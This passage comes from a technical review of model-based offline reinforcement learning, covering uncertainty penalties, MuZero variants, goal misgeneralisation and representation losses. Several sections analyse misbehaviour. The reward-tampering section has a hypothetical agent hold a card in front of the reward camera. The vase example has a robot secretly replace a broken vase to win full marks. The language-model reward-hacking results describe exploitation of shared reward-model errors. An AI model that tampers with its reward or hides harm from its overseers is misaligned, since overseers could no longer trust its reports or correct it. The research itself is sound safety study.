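Training an ensemble of whole image models would take a lot of compute, so LOMPO uses one encoder, one decoder and several small networks that predict the next latent state. At each step of a training sequence, a randomly chosen network makes the prediction. All the networks learn to match the same encoder, so their predictions share the same coordinates. Training takes about as much compute as it would for a single model.

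During imagined runs, one network draws the next latent state $z'$, and every network reports how likely it thought that state was. The penalty is the variance of the logarithms:

$$u(z,a) = \operatorname{Var}_i\left[\,\log \tilde p_i(z' \mid z, a)\,\right]$$

Suppose the latent state is a single number, two networks predict means that are 1 apart, and $z'$ falls exactly on one of the means. If both networks predict a standard deviation of 1, $u$ is about 0.06. If both predict 0.1, $u$ is 625. In these cases, the measure that Seo and colleagues used is about 0.12 and 0.69, respectively. LOMPO's penalty is therefore extremely sensitive to the standard deviations that the networks predict, and a single $\lambda$ has to suit both cases.

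A policy network then learns from equal parts of real and imagined data, with the average predicted reward minus $\lambda u$ as its reward. Rafailov and colleagues carry over MOPO's guarantee by assuming that the latent space behaves like a proper state space and that $u$ bounds the error. They acknowledge that their $u$ is a heuristic. Their tests don't check either assumption, but they do show how much the penalty helps:

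| Task | Data | LOMPO | Latent model without penalty | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking | Half-trained agent's experience | 74.9 | 44.7 | 5.3 |
| Walking | Expert | 75.8 | 24.5 | 11.8 |
| Turning a valve | Half-trained agent's experience | 71.8 | 72.4 | 11.7 |
| Flipping a pen | Half-trained agent's experience | 82.8 | 5.2 | 46.7 |
| Flipping a pen | Expert | 96.1 | 0.2 | 45.4 |
| Opening a door | Later half of training | 95.7 | 0.0 | 72.2 |
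| Opening a door | Expert | 0.0 | 0.0 | 97.4 |

Adding the penalty turned failure into success on the pen task and on one of the door datasets. On the door task with expert data, LOMPO scored zero, while imitation almost matched the expert. Rafailov and colleagues attribute this to the narrowness of expert data, which makes the dynamics hard to learn. We can't tell from the score alone whether the penalty missed bad predictions or kept the robot from attempting anything.

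Rafailov and colleagues also trained a real robot arm to close a drawer, using 1,000 recordings from an earlier project. The reward came from a classifier trained on 200 labelled images to tell an open drawer from a closed one. The robot pushed the drawer in 24 of 25 trials but fully closed it in only 19. The three other methods never succeeded. The researchers suspect that the classifier misclassified slightly open drawers as closed. If so, the remaining failures came from errors in the reward, which a penalty on uncertain transitions cannot detect.

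### A walking robot with physical states

A more recent method keeps MOPO's penalty but avoids the latent space. Li, Krause and Hutter (2025), in *Offline Robotic World Model*, trained a model of the four-legged robot ANYmal on recordings alone. A recurrent network summarises the last 32 observations, and five heads each predict the next one. The penalty is the variance of these five predictions, so it is computed over the robot's observations rather than the network's internal state.

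This variance rose with the error when the model ran on its own predictions, unlike the disagreement in *Biased Dreams*. This agrees with the good ranking Singh found in a model of the same design. But Singh's estimate needed a larger correction for longer runs, so a fixed $\lambda$ would probably be wrong at some lengths even here.

Li and colleagues trained policies with different values of $\lambda$. At 0.5 or below, the policy earned high rewards in the model but failed badly outside it, either colliding or not walking at all. At 2.0 or above, the policy stayed where uncertainty was low and became too conservative. A value in between worked, and they report that a policy learned entirely from recorded data ran on the physical robot.

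The useful range of weights was narrow, and Li and colleagues identified it by testing the policies outside the model, which a team with only a dataset can't do. The imagined reward is a poor guide to choosing the weight because it was highest for policies that failed. The team also can't simply copy a weight from another task, since the best weight varied widely between Chen and colleagues' datasets.

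### MuZero without a penalty

MuZero's designers also trained it on a fixed dataset, without adding any caution. *Online and Offline Reinforcement Learning by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Hubert and colleagues, 2021) introduced MuZero Unplugged, in which every policy target comes from reanalyse and the agent never acts in the environment during training.

They tested it on 46 Atari games with 200 million recorded frames each. Its median normalised score was 265.3%, compared with 155.6% for the best alternative and 54.0% for imitation with the same network. In 44 of the games, it did at least as well as the agent that had produced the data. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still presents MuZero-style learning as attractive when only logged data are available.

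The amount of data probably helps explain these results, which are surprising if one expects a search to exploit every error in its model. The recordings also contain accidental actions, because the games sometimes repeated the previous action instead of the chosen one.

The policy prior implicitly steers the search towards familiar actions, but this should help less in MuZero Unplugged than in ordinary MuZero. In ordinary MuZero, the prior is trained to imitate searches that also choose the agent's actions, so it favours actions that are common in the model's training data. In MuZero Unplugged, a different agent chose the recorded actions, while the prior is trained to imitate new searches inside the model, and no term in the loss keeps the prior close to the recorded actions. With continuous actions, the search considers only actions sampled from the policy and might never try the recorded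 one, so Schrittwieser and colleagues added the recorded action to the root of each search with a prior of 25%.

Much of the benefit came from looking just one step ahead. When the policy head imitated the recorded actions, sampling from it scored 54.0%, choosing the action with the highest one-step value scored 159.2%, and a full search scored 169.7%. When the policy head was trained by reanalyse, the same three methods scored 203.2%, 239.9% and 265.3%.

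The lack of caution was a bigger problem on small datasets. With 40 recorded episodes of a cart-pole task, MuZero Unplugged scored 343 out of 1,000 at the end of training, while another method reached 869. MuZero Unplugged had reached 594 earlier in training, and Schrittwieser and colleagues attribute the decline to overfitting of the model and value function. They also note that the reward head can't learn the reward of an action missing from the data, which they say limits how much the policy can improve.

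### One step instead of a tree

*Efficient Offline Policy Optimization with a Learned Model* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2022) argues that the tree search itself is a weakness when data are limited. As the search goes deeper, it leaves the region the data cover. The dynamics function then predicts unreliable latent states, the other heads make predictions from them, and the resulting errors enter the policy targets.

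Their alternative, ROSMO, trains the same kind of value-equivalent model but unrolls it for only one step when computing targets. For each action it estimates the *advantage*, which is how much better the action is than the value head's estimate for the current state:

$$A(z,a) = \tilde r + \gamma\, v(z') - v(z), \qquad \pi_{\text{target}}(a \mid z) \propto \pi_{\text{prior}}(a \mid z)\, e^{A(z,a)}$$

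Value targets combine recorded rewards with the value head's estimate a few steps later, without any search.

Even planning one step ahead can go wrong. Suppose a familiar action has a prior of 0.99 and an advantage of 0, while an unfamiliar one has a prior of 0.01 and an advantage that the model wrongly estimates as 5. The target then gives the unfamiliar action a probability of 60%. ROSMO therefore adds a loss that pulls the policy towards recorded actions, but only those with a positive estimated advantage, to avoid copying poor actions in the data.

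Liu and colleagues tested their diagnosis on three small tasks. With many simulations, MuZero Unplugged did badly when the search could go deep, and limiting the depth removed much of the problem. This is the most direct evidence that the errors grow with depth. In a ball-catching game where random actions had replaced half of the agent's choices in the data, MuZero Unplugged scored 0.40 and ROSMO 0.92, although MuZero Unplugged's results varied widely between runs.

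On 12 Atari games, averaged over the middle half of the results, ROSMO scored 194% of what the agent that collected the data did, compared with 151% for MuZero Unplugged. ROSMO reached 150% in one hour, while MuZero Unplugged took 17.8 hours. Liu and colleagues used their own smaller version of MuZero Unplugged, with 20 simulations per search, so its score can't be compared with the original's 265.3%. MuZero Unplugged still scored higher in some games, such as Asterix, where it got 29,062 to ROSMO's 25,740.

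On Ms. Pacman, ROSMO did best when it combined one-step planning with regularization towards recorded actions. One-step planning alone eventually did better than regularization alone. With little data, it wasn't enough by itself. Neither part measures uncertainty, so ROSMO's success is evidence for using short plans and familiar actions. It doesn't show whether a latent uncertainty estimate would have helped.

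### Penalising the value heads

A planner can also penalise uncertainty in the value estimates, which supply most of the estimated return. *Finetuning Offline World Models in the Real World* (Feng, Hansen and colleagues, 2023) does this with TD-MPC, the predecessor of TD-MPC2, by penalising disagreement among value heads during planning. One can change the penalty weight $\lambda$ at decision time without retraining the model.

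The penalty fails when the heads share an error. If several heads were trained like TD-MPC2's, on targets that include overrated actions, their predictions could all be too high and still agree. They would also agree if a wrong dynamics prediction led to a familiar latent state.

Feng and colleagues first train a model on recordings from a real robot and then let the agent collect more data by planning. They report that the agent learns seen and unseen tasks from a few trials, even when the original data are limited. But those trials also correct the model, so the method depends less on the penalty than it would if the agent could never test a plan.

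### When each kind of caution fails

Penalising uncertainty about transitions, as LOMPO does, does not guard against reward errors when the transition is familiar. In MOPO, each network predicts both the reward and the next state, so the penalty partly covers errors in both. None of the methods above penalises disagreement among reward heads alone, and such a penalty would do little where rewards are rare.

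Conservative Q-Learning (CQL), which has no model, puts the caution in the values by training them to be low for actions outside the data. Schrittwieser and colleagues list its scores beside MuZero Unplugged's when both learned from only 1% of the Atari data:

| Game | CQL | MuZero Unplugged |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | 19.3 | −16.2 |
| Qbert | 14,012 | 6,953 |
| Breakout | 61 | 252 |
| Seaquest | 779 | 4,964 |
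| Asterix | 592 | 27,221 |

In Pong, CQL played almost perfectly while MuZero Unplugged lost most of the points. In Asterix, CQL scored about a fiftieth as much as MuZero Unplugged. The two methods differ in much more than pessimism, so these scores can't isolate its effect, but they do show that the more pessimistic method doesn't always score higher when data are scarce.

An agent that adds pessimism to a latent model can also perform worse than imitation. Liu and colleagues built versions of MOReL and COMBO on a Dreamer-type model for Ms. Pacman. COMBO is a successor to MOPO that lowers the values of imagined states and actions outside the data, without an explicit uncertainty estimate. MOReL scored 1,476 and COMBO 1,538, compared with 2,733 for imitation, 4,539 for MuZero Unplugged and 5,020 for ROSMO. These results come from a single game, and the world model, rather than the pessimism,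 may have caused the low scores.

Staying close to the recorded actions works well when those actions are good, as on the door task, but is too restrictive when the task changes. In data recorded from a half-cheetah running, the best episode earned 1,809 points when rescored with a reward for jumping. Three methods that keep the policy near the data scored between 17 and 1,070 on the jumping task, while MOPO scored 4,017 by allowing the policy to leave the data, subject to a penalty.

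Familiar actions aren't always safe either. If the model encodes glossy ice as a dry floor, a policy that stays close to the data in latent space will drive fast on the ice, because that is the recorded action for a dry floor.

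## When the reward signal itself leaves the goal undetermined

A penalty on uncertain predictions makes an agent careful about the reward it would receive, but this reward may not reflect what the designers wanted. The robot arm that closed a drawer got its reward from a classifier that probably mistook slightly open drawers for closed ones. With enough data, a reward head trained on that classifier's output would confidently and correctly predict a full reward for leaving the drawer slightly open.

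Even when the reward is exactly what the designers intended, the training data may not show what it is for.

### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. Reaching the coin earned 10 points and ended the level, and nothing else earned a reward. The goals "reach the coin" and "reach the end" therefore fitted the data equally well.

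The researchers then placed the coin at random. The agents still got past the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal.

Some agents still get the coin by accident, so the success rate can be misleading. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the agent got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The small difference may reflect only better avoidance of monsters and lava.

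These agents had no planning model. They were trained with PPO, which improves a policy directly with the help of a value estimate, so the experiment doesn't show what MuZero would do. But the value estimate, called the *critic*, corresponds to MuZero's value head, and it made a similar mistake. Across 950 images, the critic gave much higher values at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin's presence made no discernible difference.

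The policy and the critic also learned different goals. When Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable, the critic's value was highest just before the wall, but the agent ran through the wall all 114 times it got there. MuZero's reward head, value head and policy prior could also learn different goals, so someone who examined only one of them could misjudge what the agent will do.

More varied training data reduced the problem. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly improved the results. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins spread over the last 20% of each level learned to find coins anywhere. In a maze game, however, Langosco and colleagues found that the agent kept heading for the usual corner until they varied the goal's location over quite a large region.

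The uncertainty about the coin is epistemic because more data can remove it. But the extra data have to include levels where the coin is somewhere else, so somebody first has to notice that the coin is always at the end of the level in the existing data.

### Why several reward heads can agree

For an ideal learner that weighs both rules by their probability, Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{P(\text{coin} \mid D)}{P(\text{end} \mid D)} = \frac{P(\text{coin})}{P(\text{end})} \cdot \frac{P(D \mid \text{coin})}{P(D \mid \text{end})}$$

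where $D$ is the training data. Both rules predict every recorded reward, so the last fraction is 1. After a million levels, this learner would be exactly as unsure as it was at the start.

An ensemble of reward heads may not preserve this uncertainty, because training can lead every head to the same solution. Suppose each head predicts $w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$. The input $x_1$ is 1 when the agent reaches the coin, and $x_2$ is 3 when it reaches the end wall, which fills more of the screen. Otherwise both are 0. In training the agent always reaches the coin and the wall together, so any weights with $w_1 + 3w_2 = 10$ fit perfectly.

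Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to its input, so weights that start near zero end at about $w_1 = 1$ and $w_2 = 3$. Every head then predicts about 9 points for reaching the end without the coin, where the real reward is 0, and about 1 point for reaching the coin elsewhere, where the real reward is 10. If the starting weights have a standard deviation of 0.1, each prediction also has a standard deviation of about 0.1 across the heads, although both predictions are wrong by about 9 points.

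More varied starting weights would make the heads disagree more, but that wouldn't help if the encoder had discarded information about the coin. The encoder can do this without raising the loss as long as the coin is always beside the wall.

### Shared errors in language-model training

Researchers have studied shared errors most directly in *reward models*, networks that developers of language models often train to score responses. A reward model learns from people's choices between pairs of responses. It has no dynamics function and does not plan, so results about it apply to MuZero only by analogy.

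Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, trained 25 reward models for each task and model size by pretraining a language model five times with different random seeds and fine-tuning each version five times. The reward models had nearly identical accuracy on familiar data. For the largest size on a summarisation task, accuracy averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two models with different pretraining were each used to pick the best of 16 summaries, their picks differed more than half the time.

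Averaging several reward models made use of this disagreement. Summaries chosen by one of the largest models beat the original language model's summaries 85.3% of the time. The win rate rose to 87.3% with an average of five models that shared their pretraining, and to 90% with five whose pretraining differed. An even larger reward model trained on the same data judged the summaries, so it could share the smaller models' errors, but a second judge without that training also favoured ensembles.

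Reward heads that share one encoder resemble the models that share their pretraining, which were the less useful kind of ensemble. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes a later comparison with a similar result. Ensembles built with LoRA, a low-compute way of fine-tuning the layers inside a network, prevented reward hacking better than linear ensembles did.

Models with different pretraining still all shared some errors. A language model trained against an ensemble put about half its answers in list form, compared with about 8% of answers in the human preference data. Summaries doubled in length and copied more of the source text. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained for factual accuracy instead, summaries became shorter and contained fewer numbers.

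The length error probably began with a real pattern, since the summaries people preferred were slightly longer than the ones they rejected. Any model that learned this pattern could extend it to summaries far longer than those in the data. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles can be overconfident far from the training data, as the classifiers trained on the two crescents were. Optimisation moves the responses there, where all the models may make the same mistake.

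### Planning for the worst explanation

An agent could keep all the explanations that fit its data and choose the plan with the best worst-case outcome across them. Suppose the coin is halfway along a level and taking it doesn't end the level.

| Plan | Reward if the coin matters | Reward if the end matters | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run past the coin to the end | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Take the coin and stop | 10 | 0 | 0 |
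| Take the coin and run to the end | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The cautious agent takes the coin and runs to the end. If taking the coin did end the level, every plan would have a worst case of 0, and the agent would need help.

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, define an idealised agent of this kind. It starts with a countable set of world models, each with a prior probability, and updates the probabilities as it observes the world. At each step it keeps the most probable models until they cover more than a fraction $\beta$ of the total probability. Calling these models $\mathcal{M}^\beta$, it plans with

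$$\pi^\beta = \arg\max_\pi \min_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}^\beta} V_\nu^\pi$$

where $V_\nu^\pi$ is the value of policy $\pi$ in model $\nu$. If even the best plan has a worst case of 0, the agent lets a mentor choose the action. The mentor can be a person or a policy already known to be safe. The agent also consults the mentor at other times, and is more likely to do so when the mentor might earn much more.

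In the long run, the agent does at least as well as the mentor and consults it with a probability that falls to zero. The safety guarantee concerns any event $E$ that has never happened, such as the robot breaking a vase for the first time. It compares the true environment $\mu$ with an imaginary copy, $\mu_E$, that behaves identically until $E$ happens and gives a reward of 0 for ever afterwards. If the copy has prior probability $w(\mu_E)$, then over the agent's whole lifetime

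$$P(\text{the agent is the first to cause } E) \le \frac{1-\beta}{w(\mu_E)}$$

Until $E$ happens, $\mu$ and $\mu_E$ make the same predictions, so no observation can make the copy less probable relative to the truth. As long as the agent keeps the copy in its set, any plan that immediately causes $E$ has a worst case of 0. The agent then chooses another plan or asks the mentor. (The proof assumes that real rewards are always above 0.)

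The designers don't have to define the event or even be able to recognise it. But the guarantee doesn't cover harm that has already happened once or that the mentor causes. It also requires the set of models to contain the true environment and, for every event to be avoided, the copy for that event. Cohen and Hutter ensure this by including every model that a computer could run within certain limits of time and memory, which makes the agent intractable in practice.

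The required pessimism can be extreme. If the copy has a prior probability of one in a million, keeping the risk below 1% requires a $\beta$ of 0.99999999. Cohen and Hutter note that first letting the mentor choose actions for a long period could raise the probability of the true environment, and the copy's probability would rise with it. Rigter (2022), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, warns more generally that worst-case planning can sacrifice performance in most situations to protect against a very unlikely one.

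### Could a value-equivalent model supply the alternatives?

In theory, the class of value-equivalent models includes many of the copies that Cohen and Hutter's agent needs. The copy $\mu_E$ satisfies proper value equivalence if no policy in the chosen set ever causes $E$, because each policy then has the same value in $\mu_E$ as in the real environment. If a policy in the set does cause $E$, the copy gives that policy too low a value and is not properly value equivalent.

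However, a MuZero-style agent plans with one trained model, or a few in an ensemble, rather than the whole class. Nothing in the loss leads any of these models to predict 0 after an event that has never occurred. If five reward heads all predict about 9, their minimum is also about 9.

The copy also has to detect and remember that $E$ has happened. A latent model can't do this if its encoder merges the situations before and after $E$, as with the intact and broken vase. Unprecedented events are especially likely to involve details that the encoder drops, because those details have never affected the reward and training hasn't pushed the encoder to keep them. In Cohen and Hutter's theory, the world models predict observations as well as rewards, so a model that ignores a visible detail makes worse predictions.

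A latent agent could come closer by using several encoders that retain different details, along with reward functions that fall to 0 when those details change. But training on rewards alone wouldn't produce such functions. Designers would have to choose the details by hand and would miss dangers they hadn't thought of, which Cohen and Hutter's agent is supposed to avoid.

### The signal and what it stands for

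In CoinRun, moving the coin resolves the ambiguity, but *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) describes one that no amount of data can resolve in favour of the intended goal. If people send an agent a large reward because something in the world satisfied them, the agent may conclude that sending the reward was what satisfied them, and "no observation can refute that".

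In *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea, Cohen explains the idea with an imaginary box that displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as its reward. Normally, the number on the box and the number the camera reads are the same, so the agent can explain its rewards by either one.

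Now suppose the agent holds a card with a 1 on it in front of the camera. It receives a reward of 1, whatever the box displays. The experiment confirms that the reward depends on what the camera reads. A reward head trained on this experience would become more accurate and more certain, which would give the agent more reason to leave the card there and make it less likely to do what people wanted.

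Cohen and Hutter suggested in their earlier paper that pessimism might discourage such experiments. Suppose an agent earns 0.8 per step by doing its job and considers two models equally probable. In one, tampering with the signal earns 1 per step. In the other, the reward depends on whether the operators are satisfied, and tampering earns 0.1. An agent that maximises its average return would try tampering once. If it works, the agent gains an extra 0.2 per step from then on, which totals about 67 points with a discount factor of 0.997. If it doesn't, the agent loses 0.7 once and goes back to work. A pessimistic agent doesn't try, because it considers the worst case, a loss of 0.7.

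This protection works only if the agent retains the model in which the operators' satisfaction matters. MuZero trains every reward head to predict the reward number it receives, so after successful tampering, its training data would contradict that model. Cohen and Hutter call their argument informal and ask for more rigour before anyone relies on it. In the later paper, Cohen and colleagues raise concerns about all the remedies they discuss, including risk aversion, imitating people and planning only a short way ahead.

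One objection is that training with rewards needn't produce an agent that pursues rewards. Rewards strengthen whatever behaviour came before them. If the agent never tampers with the signal early in training, it may settle on other goals before it is able to. The interviewers on Hear This Idea mention arguments like this. CoinRun offers some support, since its agents pursued neither the reward nor the coin.

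The objection seems weaker for an agent that plans as MuZero does. Its search adds up predicted rewards, so a high predicted reward for tampering could lead the search to favor tampering even if the agent had never tried it. The policy prior might still keep the search away from such an unusual action, and a short search wouldn't reach the end of a plan that takes hundreds of steps.

We also don't know what a reward head would predict for tampering before the agent has tried it. Its predictions might follow the camera's reading, the number on the box, or something else that always accompanied reward in training. An Atari agent probably doesn't represent the equipment that delivers its score. The argument is about much more capable agents with detailed models of the world, and nobody has tested it on a MuZero-style agent of that kind.

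### Values that depend on things people can't see

Even if the agent never interferes with the signal, people can reward only what they notice. John Wentworth's essay *The Pointers Problem* argues that human values are about hidden variables in people's own models of the world. He imagines an AI that learns someone's preferences by showing them pictures of possible worlds. One world has a genocide in a distant country, but the pictures don't show it. The person ranks that world about as highly as one without the genocide, although they would strongly prefer the world without it if they knew about it.

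*The pointers problem distilled*, a short restatement of the argument, concludes that an AI trained on such feedback would optimise people's estimates of their values. The AI could learn that suffering is acceptable as long as nobody sees it.

Suppose the robot's owner cares about a vase because it belonged to her grandmother. The robot breaks it and replaces it with an identical one before she gets home, and she gives the robot full marks for a tidy house. To her, the original and the copy are different things, but neither the camera images nor her ratings distinguish them. A reward head could therefore predict her ratings perfectly, with no disagreement in the ensemble, from a latent state that doesn't represent whether the vase is the original.

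## Training changes that tie the latent state to the world

If the camera can't show whether the vase is the grandmother's original, no training loss can make the latent state represent it. Plain MuZero can also leave out things the camera does show, such as whether the vase is broken, because its only training targets are rewards, values and search results. Researchers have added several losses that constrain the latent state more directly. Most push it to keep more detail, but one is designed to remove detail, so the losses differ in how much they help a person read the reward head or trust an uncertainty estimate.

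### Matching the encoded next state

When the dynamics function predicts a latent state during training, the stored game also contains the observation that really followed. Encoding that observation gives another latent state for the same moment, and a *consistency loss* penalises the difference between the two. Ye and colleagues added one to EfficientZero because a reward is a single number, often zero, and value targets are noisy. A latent state supplies at least a few hundred numbers to match. Over five imagined steps, the loss is

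$$\ell^c = -\sum_{k=1}^{5} \cos\Big( q\big(m(z^k)\big),\ m\big(h(o_{t+k})\big) \Big)$$

where $h$ is the encoder, and $m$ and $q$ are small networks trained with the model. The cosine is highest when the two vectors point in the same direction. Training adjusts only the predicted side and treats the encoded side as a fixed target.

Removing the consistency loss cut EfficientZero's average score from 194% of human performance to 88%, and its median from 109% to 34%. No other component that Ye and colleagues removed mattered as much. They also trained decoders to reconstruct pictures from the states of finished networks trained with and without the loss, leaving the networks themselves unchanged. The decoders produced good pictures from both networks' encoded states, but produced recognisable pictures from predicted states only when the network had trained with the loss.

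Hansen, Su and Wang (2023), in *TD-MPC2*, compare the latent states directly:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H} \lambda^t \left[\, \lVert z'_t - h(o'_t) \rVert^2 + \text{CE}(\hat r_t, r_t) + \text{CE}(\hat q_t, q_t) \,\right]$$

Here $z'_t$ is the predicted next state, $o'_t$ is the next observation, and the cross-entropy terms (CE) compare predicted rewards and values with their targets. The factor $\lambda$ can give later steps less weight. TD-MPC2 also splits the latent state into groups of positive numbers, with each group adding up to 1. This limits how far apart two latent states can be, but a change in a trivial detail can still move the state further than a change in an important one.

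A consistency loss makes the reward head easier to test, because results on encoded states also apply to imagined states if the two match. However, the individual numbers in the latent state still have no assigned meanings.

The loss also doesn't determine what the encoder keeps. If the encoder represents an intact vase and a broken one identically, the predicted state can still match the encoded one perfectly. If it distinguishes them, the dynamics function has to track that difference too, which plain MuZero doesn't require. But a detail that is hard to predict raises the loss, so training may make the encoder discard it.

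If predicted states match encoded ones, an uncertainty estimator trained on encoded states should give fewer false alarms on imagined ones. Disagreement tracked error fairly well in Vakalis's test of TD-MPC2, which is trained with a loss that matches the two. Dreamer's training also matches predicted states to encoded ones, but its rollouts still drifted to familiar regions.

Low prediction loss doesn't guarantee good planning. In *ATM*, Chen and colleagues measured how well a small network could infer actions from pairs of encoded real states. On three tasks, this measure tracked planning success much better than the model's prediction loss did.

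The extra computation is mainly in training, when the agent has to encode five future observations for each starting point. The benefit seems to be largest when data are limited, as they were for EfficientZero. Guei and colleagues trained for longer and found that adding a consistency loss raised the Breakout score at three of four decoder settings, by 28 to 33 points on scores of around 350, and lowered it slightly at the fourth. In Go, it raised the rating at two settings and lowered it at the other two.

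### Reconstructing the observation

A decoder that has to redraw the observation gives the encoder a reason to keep whatever is visible. To stop the decoder from leaving out small objects, such as the ball in Breakout, Anand and colleagues added the largest single error to the usual average over all pixels when they trained MuZero with a decoder:

$$\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{i} (X_i - Y_i)^2 + \max_i\, (X_i - Y_i)^2$$

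$X$ and $Y$ are the real and decoded images. A 96 by 96 colour image has 27,648 values. If the decoder leaves out a four-pixel ball and each of the ball's 12 values is off by 1, the average error is about 0.0004, but the largest error is 1.

Reconstruction makes the reward head's inputs easier to interpret than a consistency loss does, because a person can look at the decoded image to see what situation a prediction is about, though not which details the head uses. It also helps somewhat with uncertainty, because the encoder can't give two training images that look different the same latent state without raising the loss. The delivery robot's latent state would have to record how glossy a floor is. But the loss applies only to training images, so the encoder could still give a new patch of ice the same latent state as a glossy floor. Uncertainty estimates based on latent states would then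 miss the danger, as they would without a decoder.

The main drawback of training a decoder is that it uses up model capacity. *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction* (Zhang, McAllister and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a self-driving car, whose cameras mostly record things that don't matter for driving, such as cloud shapes and building architecture. A decoder has to reconstruct all of these. Hansen and colleagues add that predicting raw observations far ahead is difficult and doesn't necessarily lead to good control. *Time-Aware World Model for Adaptive Prediction and Control* (2025), which builds on TD-MPC2, makes the same argument against decoding and also mentions the computation it takes.

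### Results on new levels and new tasks

Anand and colleagues compared three additional losses for MuZero on Procgen, a set of 16 video games. The losses were reconstruction, a *self-predictive* loss, which is a form of consistency loss, and a *contrastive* loss, which trains the model to pick out the encoding of the real future frame from those of unrelated frames. The table shows average scores on new levels, with 1 as the highest possible score.

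| Training levels | MuZero | With reconstruction | With contrastive loss | With self-predictive loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| 100 | 0.29 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| 500 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| Unlimited | 0.68 | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.83 |

All three losses helped, but only a little with 10 levels. With 500 levels, the contrastive version matched plain MuZero's final score using a third of the data. The high score for reconstruction with unlimited levels comes from only two runs. Even with 500 levels, reconstruction's average varied between 0.54 and 0.75 across five runs.

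The averages hide large differences between games. With 500 levels, the self-predictive loss raised the score in Plunder from 0.17 to 0.91 but lowered it in Dodgeball from 0.77 to 0.41. The contrastive loss lowered the Dodgeball score more, to 0.29.

Anand and colleagues attached a decoder to plain MuZero to see what information it had kept, without letting the decoder influence the rest of the network. In Chaser, a maze game with enemies, the decoded images showed the character's position precisely at the current step but not five steps ahead. With the reconstruction loss, the model could predict the position over several steps. They found plain MuZero's failure surprising because, in theory, a value-equivalent model needs to capture only what matters for the task, and the character's position clearly does. They suggest that rewards alone may be too weak a signal for learning even the task-relevant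 dynamics of complex games. Yet the median Chaser score was 0.24 with or without reconstruction, compared with 0.89 for each of the other two losses, so a model whose states are easier to decode doesn't necessarily plan better.

Some of the benefit may not depend on planning. A Q-learning agent scored 0.36 on new levels. It scored 0.45 when it also learned a value-equivalent model but did not plan with it, and 0.54 when that model was also trained with a reconstruction loss, slightly above plain MuZero's 0.50.

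The losses helped much less when the reward function changed. On Meta-World, a set of tasks for a simulated robot arm, Anand and colleagues trained agents on 10 or 45 tasks, tested them on new ones, and then let them practise the new tasks. These are the success rates:

| Test | MuZero | With reconstruction | With contrastive loss | With self-predictive loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 training tasks | 97.6% | 97.8% | 78.1% | 82.5% |
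| New tasks | 26.5% | 25.0% | 17.0% | 17.8% |
| New tasks after practice | 94.1% | 97.5% | 60.0% | 51.3% |
| 45 training tasks | 77.2% | 74.9% | 57.5% | 54.4% |
| New tasks | 17.7% | 18.5% | 12.5% | 16.0% |
| New tasks after practice | 76.7% | 81.7% | 77.3% | 77.2% |

Reconstruction made little difference before practice, and the other two losses lowered success even on the training tasks. Anand and colleagues suggest that the model may over-represent features that matter for the training tasks, and that the data may cover too little of what the new tasks require. The agent also has to discover what the new reward is, and a better model of the arm's movements doesn't provide that information.

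### DeepMDP and its bound on value error

Gelada, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *DeepMDP*, show what a model gains if it predicts both rewards and next latent states accurately. With $\rho$ for the reward head and $d$ for the dynamics function, the two losses in a deterministic environment are

$$L_R = \left| R(s,a) - \rho(h(s), a) \right|, \qquad L_P = \lVert h(s') - d(h(s), a) \rVert$$

In a random environment, $L_P$ becomes the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one would have to move probability to turn the predicted distribution of next states into the real one. If $L_R$ and $L_P$ now stand for the largest losses over all states and actions, the error in the model's value for a policy is at most

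$$\left| Q_\pi(s,a) - \tilde Q_\pi(h(s),a) \right| \ \le\ \frac{L_R + \gamma K_V L_P}{1-\gamma}$$

$K_V$ is the most that the policy's value in the model can change per unit of latent distance. The bound is useful only if $K_V$ is small, which means that nearby latent states must have similar values. Gelada and colleagues guarantee this for the model's optimal policy by requiring smooth rewards and transitions. If the predicted reward changes by at most $K_R$ per unit of latent distance, and one step multiplies the distance between two latent states by at most $K_P$, then

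$$K_V = \frac{K_R}{1 - \gamma K_P}, \qquad \text{provided that } K_P < \frac{1}{\gamma}$$

With MuZero's Atari discount, the distance between two latent states could grow by at most 0.3% per step. This limit is hard to meet in a game like Pong, where a tiny difference in the paddle's position decides whether it hits the ball. The encoder would have to place two nearly identical screens far apart. Gelada and colleagues call this condition relatively strong, but note that it isn't needed if every episode ends after a limited number of steps.

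If $K_R = K_P = 1$ and both losses are 0.01, the value error is at most 1 when $\gamma = 0.9$ and at most about 1,111 when $\gamma = 0.997$. With rewards between 0 and 1, no value can exceed about 333 at $\gamma = 0.997$, so the larger bound gives no useful limit on the error.

The same conditions say more about single rewards, because they limit how far imagined states can drift. In a deterministic environment, the reward predicted at imagined step $k$ is off by at most

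$$L_R + K_R L_P \left(1 + K_P + \dots + K_P^{\,k-2}\right)$$

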